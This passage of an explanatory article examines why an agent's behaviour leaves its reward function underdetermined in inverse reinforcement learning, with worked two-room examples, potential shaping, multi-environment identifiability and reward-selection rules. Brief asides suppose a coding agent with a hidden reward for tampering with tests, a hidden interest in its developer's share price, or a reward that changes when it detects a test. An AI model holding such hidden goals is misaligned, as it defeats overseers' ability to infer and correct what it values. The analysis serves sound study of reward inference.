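Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving essentially the same result in 2002 for their own models. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and steering angle. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates the formula into a part that the policy fixes, λ log π(a|s), and a part that depends only on the free function.

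### One equation for two unknowns

Cao and colleagues check the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities sum to 1, so there are n(k − 1) measurements. That leaves n free numbers, the n values of v. With two actions, each state has two unknown rewards and one measured probability. The count is the same at a pixel, where there is one brightness equation for two unknown components of velocity.

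The match is closest when γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward affects the agent's choices. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent takes action 1 in some state 80 per cent of the time. Then r₁ − r₂ = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. With r₁ on the horizontal axis and r₂ on the vertical axis, this equation gives a straight line, like the constraint line for a pixel whose brightness gradient is (1, −1). The point on the line closest to the origin is (0.693, −0.693), which corresponds to normal flow. The agent's behaviour determines the difference between the two rewards, but not their level.

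Combining measurements from different places works less well for states than for pixels. In an image, gradients point in different directions, so constraint lines from neighbouring points can cross. With γ = 0, the lines for all states are parallel, as they are for pixels along one straight edge, so no state provides a line that crosses the others, as a corner would in an image.

When γ is above zero, the line for each state also depends on the values of the states that its actions lead to:

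r₁ − r₂ = 1.386 − γ (E[v(s′) after action 1] − E[v(s′) after action 2]).

In vision, a pixel's own brightness measurements fix its constraint line, and only the smoothness prior connects it to its neighbours. In reward inference, states are connected even without a prior, because the value of one depends on where the agent can go from it. This connection still leaves n free numbers, whatever the policy is.

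One of them is harmless, because adding a constant c to v in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward and leaves the agent's choices the same in any environment of this kind. The other n − 1 can matter. The observer can work out what they are before watching the agent, because the free part of the formula, v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], depends only on the environment. Similarly, a program can find the corners in an image from a single frame, before anything has moved.

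*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a change in v shifts the scores of all the actions in a state by the same amount. The action probabilities, and therefore the likelihood of any data set, stay the same, so more data and better algorithms don't help determine the reward function.

Cao and colleagues show the effect in a randomly generated environment with 10 states and 5 actions, where 40 measurements constrain 50 unknown rewards, leaving 10 numbers free. They gave a search program the exact policy and dynamics, so there was no sampling error, and ran it from six random starting points. The reward functions it found were wrong, but their policies differed from the true one only by amounts on the order of 0.0001.

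Kang reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial IRL, in which a classifier learns to tell the agent's moves from those of an imitator. If training succeeds completely in a deterministic environment, the classifier's score for a move equals log π(a|s), the logarithm of a probability that the observer could have measured directly. Recovering a reward from this score requires further assumptions, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

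All this assumes that the observer sees the agent in every state. Skalse and colleagues add that behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards in situations the agent can't reach, which are like a blank wall in an image. For example, if a coding agent has only ever worked with sound tests, its behaviour doesn't constrain its reward for tampering with a faulty one.

### Two rooms and two buttons

A small example shows how different the remaining reward functions can be. Each minute, an agent in one of two rooms, A and B, presses one of two buttons. The "stay" button keeps it where it is, and the "switch" button takes it to the other room. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent has a probability of 0.8 of pressing whichever button leads to A, so it spends 80 per cent of its time there.

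The simplest choice is v = 0 in both rooms. The rewards are then the logarithms of the probabilities, −0.223 for pressing "stay" in A or "switch" in B, and −1.609 for the other two acts. On this reading, the agent likes pressing "stay" in A and "switch" in B, and it doesn't care where it ends up.

Now let v(A) be 1.540 and v(B) be 0. Pressing "stay" in A has a reward of −0.223 − 0.9 × 1.540 + 1.540 = −0.069. Pressing "switch" in A has a reward of −1.609 + 1.540, which is also −0.069. In B, both buttons have a reward of −1.609. On this reading, the agent's reward is higher in A than in B and doesn't depend on which button it presses.

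| Room and button | Leads to | Probability | Reward if it likes the acts | Reward if it likes being in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "stay" | A | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.069 |
| A, "switch" | B | 0.2 | −1.609 | −0.069 |
| B, "switch" | A | 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.609 |
| B, "stay" | B | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 |

The rewards are all negative, but only the differences between them matter. Adding 1.609 to every reward gives 1.386 for a favoured act and 0 for the others, or 1.540 for being in A and 0 for being in B.

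Both reward functions produce the same probabilities, so any amount of footage of this behaviour would fit them equally well. But suppose someone crosses the wires, so that "stay" moves the agent and "switch" leaves it where it is, and the agent knows this. If it likes the acts themselves, it still presses "stay" in A and "switch" in B 80 per cent of the time. Both presses now put it in B, so it spends only 20 per cent of its time in A. If it likes being in A, it changes buttons and still spends 80 per cent of its time there.

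Other choices of v give other predictions. If d stands for v(A) − v(B), the share of time in A after the rewiring works out at

e^(1.8d) / (e^(1.8d) + 4).

This gives 20 per cent for d = 0, 50 per cent for d = 0.770, and 80 per cent for d = 1.540. The share approaches 100 per cent as d increases and zero as d becomes more negative. The agent's behaviour before the rewiring therefore puts no limit on how much time it will spend in A afterwards.

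Most people would probably infer that the agent likes being in A. But Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, which amounts to assuming that the value function is constant. Here that assumption sets d = 0, which leads to the conclusion that the agent likes the acts instead.

### Potential shaping

The step from one reward function to the other is called potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed it in 1999 as a way of giving a learning agent hints without changing which behaviour is optimal. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Replacing v by v + w in Cao and colleagues' formula is potential shaping with Φ = −w.

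For example, a developer might use the number of passing tests as the potential for a coding agent. With γ = 0.9, going from 3 passing tests to 5 adds 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5 to the reward, and going back from 5 to 3 subtracts 2.3. The agent gains nothing from this bonus by breaking tests in order to fix them again. Going from 3 to 5 and back to 3 gives a discounted total of 1.5 − 0.9 × 2.3 = −0.57, the same as staying at 3 for two steps, which subtracts 0.3 at each step before discounting.

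The totals agree because the potentials of the states in between cancel. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that over a path of m steps from s₀ to sₘ, shaping changes the total discounted reward by γᵐΦ(sₘ) − Φ(s₀). Over an infinite path the first term vanishes, so all policies that start from the same state gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

The rule also implies that behaviour fixes the difference in total reward between two paths of the same length with the same start and end. In the rooms example, an agent that begins in A and is in A two minutes later has either stayed throughout or left and returned. If it likes the acts, staying brings −0.424 and leaving brings −1.810. If it likes being in A, the totals are −0.131 and −1.517. In both cases, staying brings 1.386 more.

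An observer cannot always tell from the coding agent's behaviour which reward it gets. An agent rewarded for each newly passing test can behave identically to one rewarded only for the finished program, if the extra rewards are a form of potential-based shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. Cao and colleagues ask what other changes to the reward function could leave a policy unchanged in one particular environment. Many could for a strictly optimal agent, but for the noisy agent, with λ, γ and the dynamics known, only the reward functions in their formula produce the same policy.

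### When the ambiguity does no harm

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse and colleagues make the idea precise by putting reward functions in the same class if they would produce the same data, so a method that learns from the data can at best find the right class. One can also sort reward functions by the answer they imply to the observer's question. The ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that would produce the same data also imply the same answer.

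If the data is a noisy agent's complete policy, all the reward functions that fit it have the same best policy in the same environment. Under both readings of the agent in the two rooms, for instance, the best policy is always to go to A. Skalse shows that these reward functions also rank all policies in the same order, so someone who wants to build a better agent for the same task can use any of them.

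A strictly optimal agent reveals the best policy, but usually not how the other policies rank. Noise in the agent's choices helps the observer infer that ranking. Noise also helps when people judge which of two courses of events is better. Skalse and colleagues find that unlimited comparisons reveal how much better one option is if people make mistakes more often when the options are close, but reveal only the order of the options if people make no mistakes.

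These guarantees hold only if the agent chooses in the way the observer assumes. They also don't cover what the agent likes. Liking the acts and liking being in A belong to the same class in the original rooms, so no amount of data from those rooms can separate them.

### Why a change of environment removes the guarantee

The rewiring showed that reward functions from one class can disagree once actions have new effects. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result of this kind, but it uses a more general sort of reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, while Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and the action. Skalse and Abate also let it depend on the next state, so the same action can earn different amounts depending on its outcome.

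Behaviour also leaves the reward for each outcome undetermined, because the agent's choices depend only on the average reward for each action. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, G and H. A reward function that gives 1 for either outcome has the same average as one that gives −54 for G and 56 for H, so the agent behaves the same way under both. If the odds shift to 60–40 in favour of G, the average under the first function is still 1, but under the second it is 0.6 × (−54) + 0.4 × 56 = −10, and an action that used to be attractive is now one to avoid.

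The theorem shows that this is always possible. Whatever new average rewards we choose for the actions whose outcome probabilities differ between the old and new environments, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives exactly those averages in the new environment. The proof solves two equations for each of these actions, one to keep the old average and one to set the new one. The equations never conflict, because two different sets of probabilities can't be multiples of each other.

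Skalse illustrates this with a slippery grid, where an agent trying to move right goes straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives 3 for up and right, 1 for down and right, and −1 for straight right, which also averages 1. With matching rewards in the other directions, the agent behaves identically under both functions. If the grid is no longer slippery, the agent goes right under the first function and left under the second.

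This is a worst case, and a small change in the environment does much damage only when the rewards are extreme. If the odds of G and H move only to 51–49, the payments must be −549 and 551 for the average to be −10. An observer who assumes that all payments lie between −10 and 10 can be sure that the average changes by at most 0.2. But that assumption is a prior, and the agent's behaviour provides no evidence for it.

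The theorem also depends on letting rewards vary with the next state, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward can depend only on the state and the action, each action in each state has a single reward, and there is nothing to redistribute between outcomes. This restriction doesn't restore the guarantee, because the rewards in the two rooms depend only on the room and the button, and after the rewiring they still allowed almost any share of time in A.

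The potential shaping causes the problem there. When shaping can depend on the next state, the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is calculated from the state the agent actually reaches, so it is harmless in every environment with the same γ. When the reward can depend only on the state and the action, the bonus has to be an average over the next states the action led to in the original environment. After someone crosses the wires, pressing "stay" in A still earns the bonus for landing in A, although the agent now lands in B. There is less freedom than in the theorem, since v supplies one number for each state rather than one for each action in each state, but that was enough in the two rooms.

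Changing the discount factor can also make the two agents behave differently. If γ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in the original rooms, an agent rewarded for the acts still spends 80 per cent of its time in A. For an agent rewarded for being in A, that share falls to 68 per cent, because it gives less weight to where it will be next. Skalse proves that even a tiny change in the discount factor removes the guarantee in any environment where the agent's actions affect what happens next.

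The same disagreements can be useful, because observing the agent after the rewiring would show which reward function was right. Cao and colleagues prove that observations from a second, sufficiently different environment determine the reward up to a constant.

### How the two problems correspond

With two actions per state, each state has the same number of unknowns and constraints as each image point in the aperture problem. The problems differ in what connects one point or state to another, and in whether the constraints at any single one are enough to determine its unknowns.

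| | Motion in an image | Reward function of a noisy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Two components of velocity at each pixel | One reward for each of two actions in each state |
| Measurement | Changes in brightness | The policy, in a known environment |
| Count | One equation for two unknowns per pixel | One probability for two unknowns per state |
| What the data fix | Normal flow | How much better one action is than the other, counting future reward |
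| What stays free | Motion along the edge | The value function |
| What connects different places | The smoothness prior | The environment, through the value of the next state |
| Where the data settle everything | At corners | Nowhere, as long as there is only one environment with several states |
| Where there are no data | On a blank wall | In situations the agent can't reach |
| What the observer can work out in advance | Which points will give only normal flow, from a single frame | Which changes of reward will be invisible, from the environment |
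| When a wrong choice shows | When someone tracks a recognisable point | When actions have new effects or the discount factor changes |

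## What observing the agent in other environments adds

If an agent ignores the future, the constraint lines for all its states are parallel, so no state determines its rewards the way a corner determines the motion in an image. Assuming that the rewards are the same in every state, as Lucas and Kanade assume a single velocity within a window, does not remove the ambiguity. A hundred states then give the same equation a hundred times, and the matrix for this "window" of states has rank 1, as it does on a straight edge.

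If the rewards are equal everywhere, the observer is missing only a harmless constant. If they differ, each state has its own unknown level, and those levels influence where the agent goes once it cares about the future. The observer has to change the environment to find them.

### Two environments and one reward function

Suppose the observer sees the same agent, or two agents with the same reward function, in two environments with the same states and actions. The effects of the actions may differ, or the discount factor, or both. The formula for the reward functions that fit a noisy agent then applies twice:

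r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[v₁(s′)]

r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[v₂(s′)].

Setting the right sides equal gives one linear equation for each action in each state. With n states and k actions, that makes nk equations in 2n unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂ in each state.

To see whether the solution is unique, take two solutions and subtract one from the other. The measured probabilities cancel, and the differences w₁ and w₂ satisfy

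w₁(s) − γ₁ E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂ E₂[w₂(s′)]

for every state and action. Constants always solve these equations, and they only shift all the rewards by the same amount. Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant in every solution. They prove that two policies from such a pair either fix the reward function up to a constant or fit no common reward function at all.

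The two rooms, before and after someone crosses the wires, are a value-distinguishing pair. Let D₁ = w₁(A) − w₁(B) and D₂ = w₂(A) − w₂(B). Subtracting the equation for "switch" in A from the one for "stay" in A gives D₁ = −D₂. Subtracting the equation for "stay" in B from the one for "stay" in A gives 0.1D₁ = 1.9D₂. Both equations hold only if D₁ and D₂ are zero, so w₁ and w₂ must each be constant across A and B.

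The second observation therefore determines what the agent likes. Apart from a constant, every reward function that fits the original behaviour consists of a bonus of d for being in A and a bonus of 1.386 − 0.9d for pressing "stay" in A or "switch" in B. After the rewiring, the odds that the agent heads for A are e^(1.8d) to 4. If it does so 60 per cent of the time, e^(1.8d) is 6 and d is 0.995. The bonus for the acts is then 0.490, so this agent likes both being in A and the acts themselves.

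The observer needs only one of the new policy's two probabilities to find d, so the other provides a check. Under any fixed reward function that fits the original behaviour, the agent is equally likely to head for A from either room. If it heads there 60 per cent of the time from A but 30 per cent from B, no single reward function explains both sets of observations, and one of the assumptions is wrong.

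Cao and colleagues also study an agent that steers a single number, with a reward that is a quadratic function of the number and the action. This case is especially similar to a corner, because one policy confines three of the reward's coefficients to a line in three-dimensional space, and a second policy confines them to another line. If the two lines aren't parallel, they meet at one point or not at all.

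Observing an agent as it nears a deadline can replace observing it in a second environment. On its last press, the agent has no future to consider, so if its reward comes from the acts themselves, it still chooses its favoured button 80 per cent of the time, but if its reward comes from being in A, it presses both buttons equally often. Cao and colleagues, extending a result by Kuno Kim and colleagues, prove that the way a noisy agent's behaviour changes before a known deadline can determine its reward up to a constant. This requires that the reward not change over time, that the observer know how much the agent values the final state, and that the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

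### How different the environments have to be

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is awkward to check because it covers every possible w₁ and w₂. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test. The test puts the coefficients of the 2n unknown values into a matrix with one row for each action in each state. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the crossed wires, the matrix is 4 by 4 and has the required rank of 3.

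The matrix contains only the discount factors and the effects of the actions, so an observer can run the test before watching the agent. Many pairs of environments pass. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and in all 100 runs the rank was 35, as the test requires. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed, although they differed only in how often a random step replaced the agent's move, which was 20 per cent of the time in one and 40 per cent in the other.

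Cao and colleagues warn that even if the equations pass the test, they must also be well conditioned, or small errors in the measured policies will cause large errors in the estimated reward. They suggest dividing the largest singular value of the system by the second smallest. Singular values measure how strongly the equations constrain different combinations of the unknowns, and the smallest is always zero because of the constants. For the crossed wires, the ratio is 10. If the observer leaves the wires alone and γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the rank is still 3 but the ratio is about 360.

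With that small change in γ, an agent that likes the acts heads for A 80 per cent of the time, and one that likes being in A does so 79.75 per cent of the time. The observer would need about 100,000 presses to make this difference twice its standard error. After the rewiring, the first agent heads for A 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent, so a dozen presses would usually be enough to tell them apart. The small change in γ is like a second edge almost parallel to the first.

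The observer may also have to estimate what the actions do. Rolland and colleagues show that the rank test remains valid if the second-smallest singular value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε is the maximum error in each estimated matrix of transition probabilities. In the two rooms, ε can be as high as 0.11 for the crossed wires, but only 0.004 for the small change in γ.

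A large change in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function much more accurate. Cao and colleagues gave the search program the agent's policies for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.25 in their random environment with 10 states. From all six starting points, the program recovered the true reward function up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as when it was given only one policy.

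This method assumes that the agent discounts exponentially, so a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider other weights, such as 1/(1 + t). In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the benefit one step later gives 30. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. Skalse and Abate show that observing the behaviour of agents that discount in such ways is generally not enough to work out even which policy would be best for them.

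### What more environments cannot reveal

Some preferences stay hidden in every environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of observed agents is enough to determine the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Suppose a coding agent gets extra reward whenever its developer's share price is high. If it can't affect the price in any test, the extra reward is the same whatever it does, so its behaviour never shows the preference. The preference would start to affect its behaviour if the agent gained a way to move the price.

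Observers can still make good predictions as long as the variable remains out of the agent's reach. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for when two environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third. The third environment adds n unknowns to the equations. If the rank rises by exactly n, the new equations only determine those unknowns, and every reward function that fits the first two environments gives the right policy in the third. If the rank rises by more than n, some reward function fits the first two but leads to worse behaviour in the third.

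They tested the idea on a grid where wind pushes the agent around. After observing agents under four different wind patterns, they learned nothing more about the reward from observing others. They still didn't know the reward function, but they could predict the best policy under any other wind pattern.

In another test, a simulated firm decided how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. The rank was 552, well short of the 799 needed. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), two environments determined it exactly, including the constant. The list of quantities came from economic theory about what firms value, and it is harder to say what could supply such a list for an AI system.

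### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design environments needs surprisingly few to largely determine an agent's reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that never makes mistakes and whose reward depends only on the state. Adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes such an agent's behaviour in any environment, so they treat these differences as a choice of units. They call the rest of the ambiguity experimental, and show how to remove it by designing environments.

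Their method starts with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. One environment can test all the pairs in a round, so ten rounds are enough to find the best of 1,000 states, and another ten find the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. The observer worsens the odds if the agent prefers the gamble and improves them if it prefers to stay. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, six rounds of this locate every reward to within 0.01. Estimating 1,000 unknown rewards therefore takes 26 environments.

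Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic to give an observer this much control, so they also tested a more limited version with simulated agents in 10 by 10 mazes, where the observer could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The program chose each new maze from a sample of candidates, picking the one that seemed sure to rule out the most reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error in the inferred rewards for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The best single-maze method had an error above 5.

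Changing an agent's incentives can reveal as much about its objective as changing the layout of its environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin, Jiang and Singh, considers a person who brings the same unknown reward function to every task, while each task adds a known reward of its own. The learner can choose this added reward. If the person stays in a state when the task subtracts 0.3 from its reward but leaves when the task subtracts 0.4, their own reward for that state is between 0.3 and 0.4. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find the person's reward for every state to within 0.01, however many states there are.

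The guarantee is much weaker if the learner can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues show that its total number of serious mistakes is still limited, but with 100 unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.01, the limit is about 168,000. They also can't guarantee that the learner ever finds the reward function, because if the same task keeps coming up, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing new.

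Recent work on deliberately teaching a reward function also finds that the choice of environments matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that first selects environments that rule out different reward functions, then chooses informative and inexpensive feedback within them. The resulting reward functions led to better behaviour in new environments than those learned from the same amount of feedback chosen uniformly.

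### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

These methods for inferring rewards assume that the agent knows how each environment works. If nobody tells the agent in the two rooms about the crossed wires, it will keep pressing the same buttons at first, even if it only wants to be in A. It will then spend 20 per cent of its time in A, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it likes pressing those buttons.

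Bellot and colleagues study the opposite case, where the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise but not what it believes. In their medical example, 40 per cent of the patients seen so far naturally had the blood pressure that the second drug now gives everyone. The second treatment worked for all of these patients and the first for half of them. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60 per cent once the drug has changed their blood pressure. The second treatment's average benefit could therefore be anywhere from 0.4, if it works for none of them, to 1, if it works for all of them. The first treatment's could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

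A competent system can believe anything within these limits. Theorem 1 in the paper shows, in effect, that an observer can rule out a decision if and only if its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. The first treatment's best case (0.8) is better than the second's worst case (0.4), and the second's best case (1) is better than the first's worst case (0.2), so observation rules out neither treatment.

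Whether the observer can predict the system's choice depends on how familiar the new situation is. If 90 per cent of the patients had naturally had that blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, the second treatment's benefit would be at least 0.9 and the first's at most 0.55. The observer could then be sure that the system would not choose the first treatment. With these success rates, the observer can be sure of this once the share exceeds two thirds.

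Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing a competent system in several environments gives tighter limits. But if the system learns that something about a variable has changed but not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

The limits widen if the objective is also uncertain. Suppose the system maximises its own idea of health instead of the measured benefit, and the observer knows only that the two agree at least 90 per cent of the time when the measured benefit is present. The differences of −0.4 and −0.8 then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two relate, both differences fall to −1, the lowest possible value.

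### Whether the reward stays the same

Combining evidence about a reward function from several environments works only if the reward function is the same in all of them or changes in a known way. Cao and colleagues, Rolland and colleagues, and Amin and Singh all tested their methods on simulated agents whose reward functions they held fixed, so their experiments can't show whether this condition holds for real AI systems.

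In some ways, AI systems suit these methods better than people do. A developer can run copies of one model in thousands of scenarios and change a single detail at a time. Each run can start from the same point, whereas a person remembers earlier trials and gets tired.

However, the theorems also assume that every environment has the same states and actions. The two rooms stay the same after the rewiring, but a new scenario for a coding agent usually comes with new files and new instructions. The observer has to decide whether a faulty test in one program is the same state as a faulty test in another. If it isn't, its reward is a separate unknown, so the second scenario adds unknowns as well as equations. New instructions also change what the agent is supposed to do. Amin and colleagues' model allows for this by adding a task reward to a fixed one, but the observer has to know how much the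 agent values following the instructions.

The agent's reward may also depend on features of a scenario that the observer has left out of the state, including signs that the scenario is a test. Suppose the agent likes the acts in the original rooms but has no preferences once the rooms are rewired. It then heads for A half the time from either room, so it passes the check for a common reward function. The observer calculates a bonus of 0.770 for being in A and 0.693 for the acts, a combination that the agent has never had. In the aperture problem, the corresponding mistake is to combine constraint lines from two different objects.

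A third environment, with both buttons disconnected, could expose the mistake. The inferred reward function predicts that the agent will press "stay" in A and "switch" in B two thirds of the time, and any other result would show that the three environments don't share a reward function. Extra environments can test the assumption of a shared reward function only if the observer commits to it. An observer who lets the reward change freely between environments can explain any result, because each environment then has its own free value function.

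## Rules for choosing one reward among many

An observer who can watch an agent in only one environment has to choose from the feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the behaviour. Researchers have been proposing rules for this choice since 2000. Like Horn and Schunck's smoothness penalty in vision, these rules select one answer from the many that fit the data. Several of them select rewards that fit the agent's behaviour in the two rooms perfectly but lead to different predictions about what it will do after someone crosses the wires.

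### The widest margin

Ng and Russell proposed a rule in the same paper that described the problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* considers an agent that always takes a best action and whose reward R(s) depends only on the state. Among the reward functions that make the agent's behaviour optimal, the rule picks the one that maximises

Σ [Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a₂)] − κ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over all the states. Here a* is the action the agent takes in state s, a₂ is the best alternative, and κ is a number the observer chooses. The first sum is the margin by which the agent's actions beat the alternatives. A reward of zero everywhere has no margin, so it no longer wins by default. But doubling every reward also doubles the margin, so the rule needs a limit on the size of the rewards, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) write as Rmax. The second sum is a penalty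 on the total size of the rewards. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that it encourages the reward to be non-zero in only a few states.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms never makes a mistake and always heads for A. The margin is 0.9(R(A) − R(B)) in each room, so the rule maximises

1.8(R(A) − R(B)) − κ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

If κ is less than 1.8, the best choice is the most extreme one, with R(A) = Rmax and R(B) = −Rmax. If κ is more than 1.8, both rewards are zero, which fits any behaviour. The rule therefore yields either the strongest preference for A that the limit allows or no preference. An agent with a slight preference for A would behave like one with the strongest preference, and the two could be told apart only if staying in A carried a penalty.

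The rule also predicts, independently of the margin, that the agent will still head for A after the rewiring. This follows from assuming that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out a reward for pressing particular buttons.

Cao and colleagues apply the same restriction to a noisy agent. If both buttons in a room have the same reward, the agent's odds of 4 to 1 must come entirely from the value of the next room. This gives 1.386 = 0.9(v(A) − v(B)) in both rooms, so v(A) − v(B) is 1.540 and the reward is fixed up to a constant.

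The restriction doesn't always pick out exactly one reward. Cao and colleagues show that some ambiguity remains if, for example, an agent's states alternate between morning and afternoon. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every morning reward and subtracting 1.11 from every afternoon reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the two cancel over each day. In other cases, no reward of this kind fits. If the agent headed for A 80 per cent of the time from A but 70 per cent from B, the two rooms would require differences in v of 1.540 and 0.941. Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares compromise, here 1.241, which makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible.

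A fit with a reward of this kind doesn't show that the agent cares only about states, because an agent that likes the acts, with odds of 4 to 1 in both rooms, also passes the test.

### Maximum entropy

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL in 2008. It assigns a probability to each whole path, meaning a sequence of states and actions. If every action has a definite result, the probability is

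P(path) = exp(r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + …) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer looks for the reward function that makes the recorded paths most probable.

The name comes from an argument for this formula. Suppose we know only a few averages about some drivers, such as how many miles of motorway they use per trip. Many distributions over routes match those averages, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the least predictable one, which assumes nothing beyond the averages. That distribution has the exponential form above. But the entropy is of the behaviour, so the principle gives no reason to choose between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour.

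Cao and colleagues compare this formula with the noisy agent's policy, exp((r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] − v(s))/λ). The two match if λ is 1 and v is the same in every state, so they conclude that the method tacitly treats the agent as short-sighted.

In the two-room example, the formula counts rewards only up to the end of the recorded path, so only the immediate reward can influence the last press. If the agent still has odds of 4 to 1 on that press, the immediate rewards of the two buttons must differ by 1.386. The inferred reward is then log π(a|s) plus a constant. Under this reward, the agent values the button presses themselves and will spend 20 per cent of its time in A after the rewiring.

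The formula itself can describe an agent that looks ahead. Suppose an agent in A has two presses left, doesn't discount, and gets 1.386 for each press it makes while in A, whichever button it chooses. The formula gives odds of 4 to 1 that it stays in A on the first press, because staying lets it get another 1.386 on the second. On the second press, it is equally likely to choose either button. The short-sighted reading comes from letting each button have its own reward and then fitting behaviour that stays the same until the record ends.

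Cao and colleagues find a similar problem with guided cost learning, a 2016 method by Chelsea Finn and colleagues. Even when they adapt it to environments with random outcomes, it generally finds a reward function under which every state is equally valuable. They warn that its results may not carry over to environments where actions have different effects.

Observers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a road's length and its toll. If none of the features describes the buttons, this assumption rules out a reward for pressing them, as Ng and Russell's restriction to states does.

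### Bayesian IRL and the trouble with a flat prior

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's Bayesian IRL, from 2007, makes the prior explicit. It assumes that the agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward for taking action a now and acting perfectly from then on, and β determines how often the agent makes mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives

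P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π [exp(Q*(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q*(s, a′)/β)],

where the product runs over all the observed choices and the sum over the actions available for each. The result is a probability for every reward function, and an observer who needs a single one can take the average.

We still have to choose the prior P(r). If we know nothing about the agent, it seems natural to treat all reward functions within a limited range as equally likely. Ramachandran and Amir proposed giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, because the total probability would be infinite if rewards could be any size.

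Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that this prior can favour some behaviour over others. In the two rooms, suppose that each of the four rewards is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the agent never makes a mistake. The agent then has a 34 per cent chance of always heading for A, and the same chance of always heading for B. It has a 29 per cent chance of always switching rooms, but only a 3 per cent chance of always staying in whichever room it is in. Staying put in both rooms is best only if the two "stay" buttons have almost the same reward, since otherwise the agent does better by moving once to the better room.

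### The average reward and the smallest one

To remove this bias, Lazzati and Metelli limit the value function and how much better one action can be than another, instead of limiting the rewards. For the noisy agent, this gives equal weight to every policy whose probabilities aren't too close to zero. They then average all the reward functions that meet these limits and fit the behaviour.

The average of all the reward functions that fit the behaviour is λ log π(a|s). Each of these functions has the form λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], and v(s) is spread evenly between some limit and its negative, so the terms containing v average to zero. For an agent that never makes mistakes, the average is equivalent to a reward of 1 for the actions it takes in the states it visits and 0 for any other action in those states. An observer can work out these rewards from a record of behaviour without knowing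 how the environment works.

In the two rooms, this rule again gives v = 0 and predicts that the agent will spend 20 per cent of its time in A after the rewiring. Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a 10 by 10 grid, where a demonstrator moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, each action moved the agent in the opposite direction, but an agent planning with the average reward still tried to repeat the demonstrator's actions.

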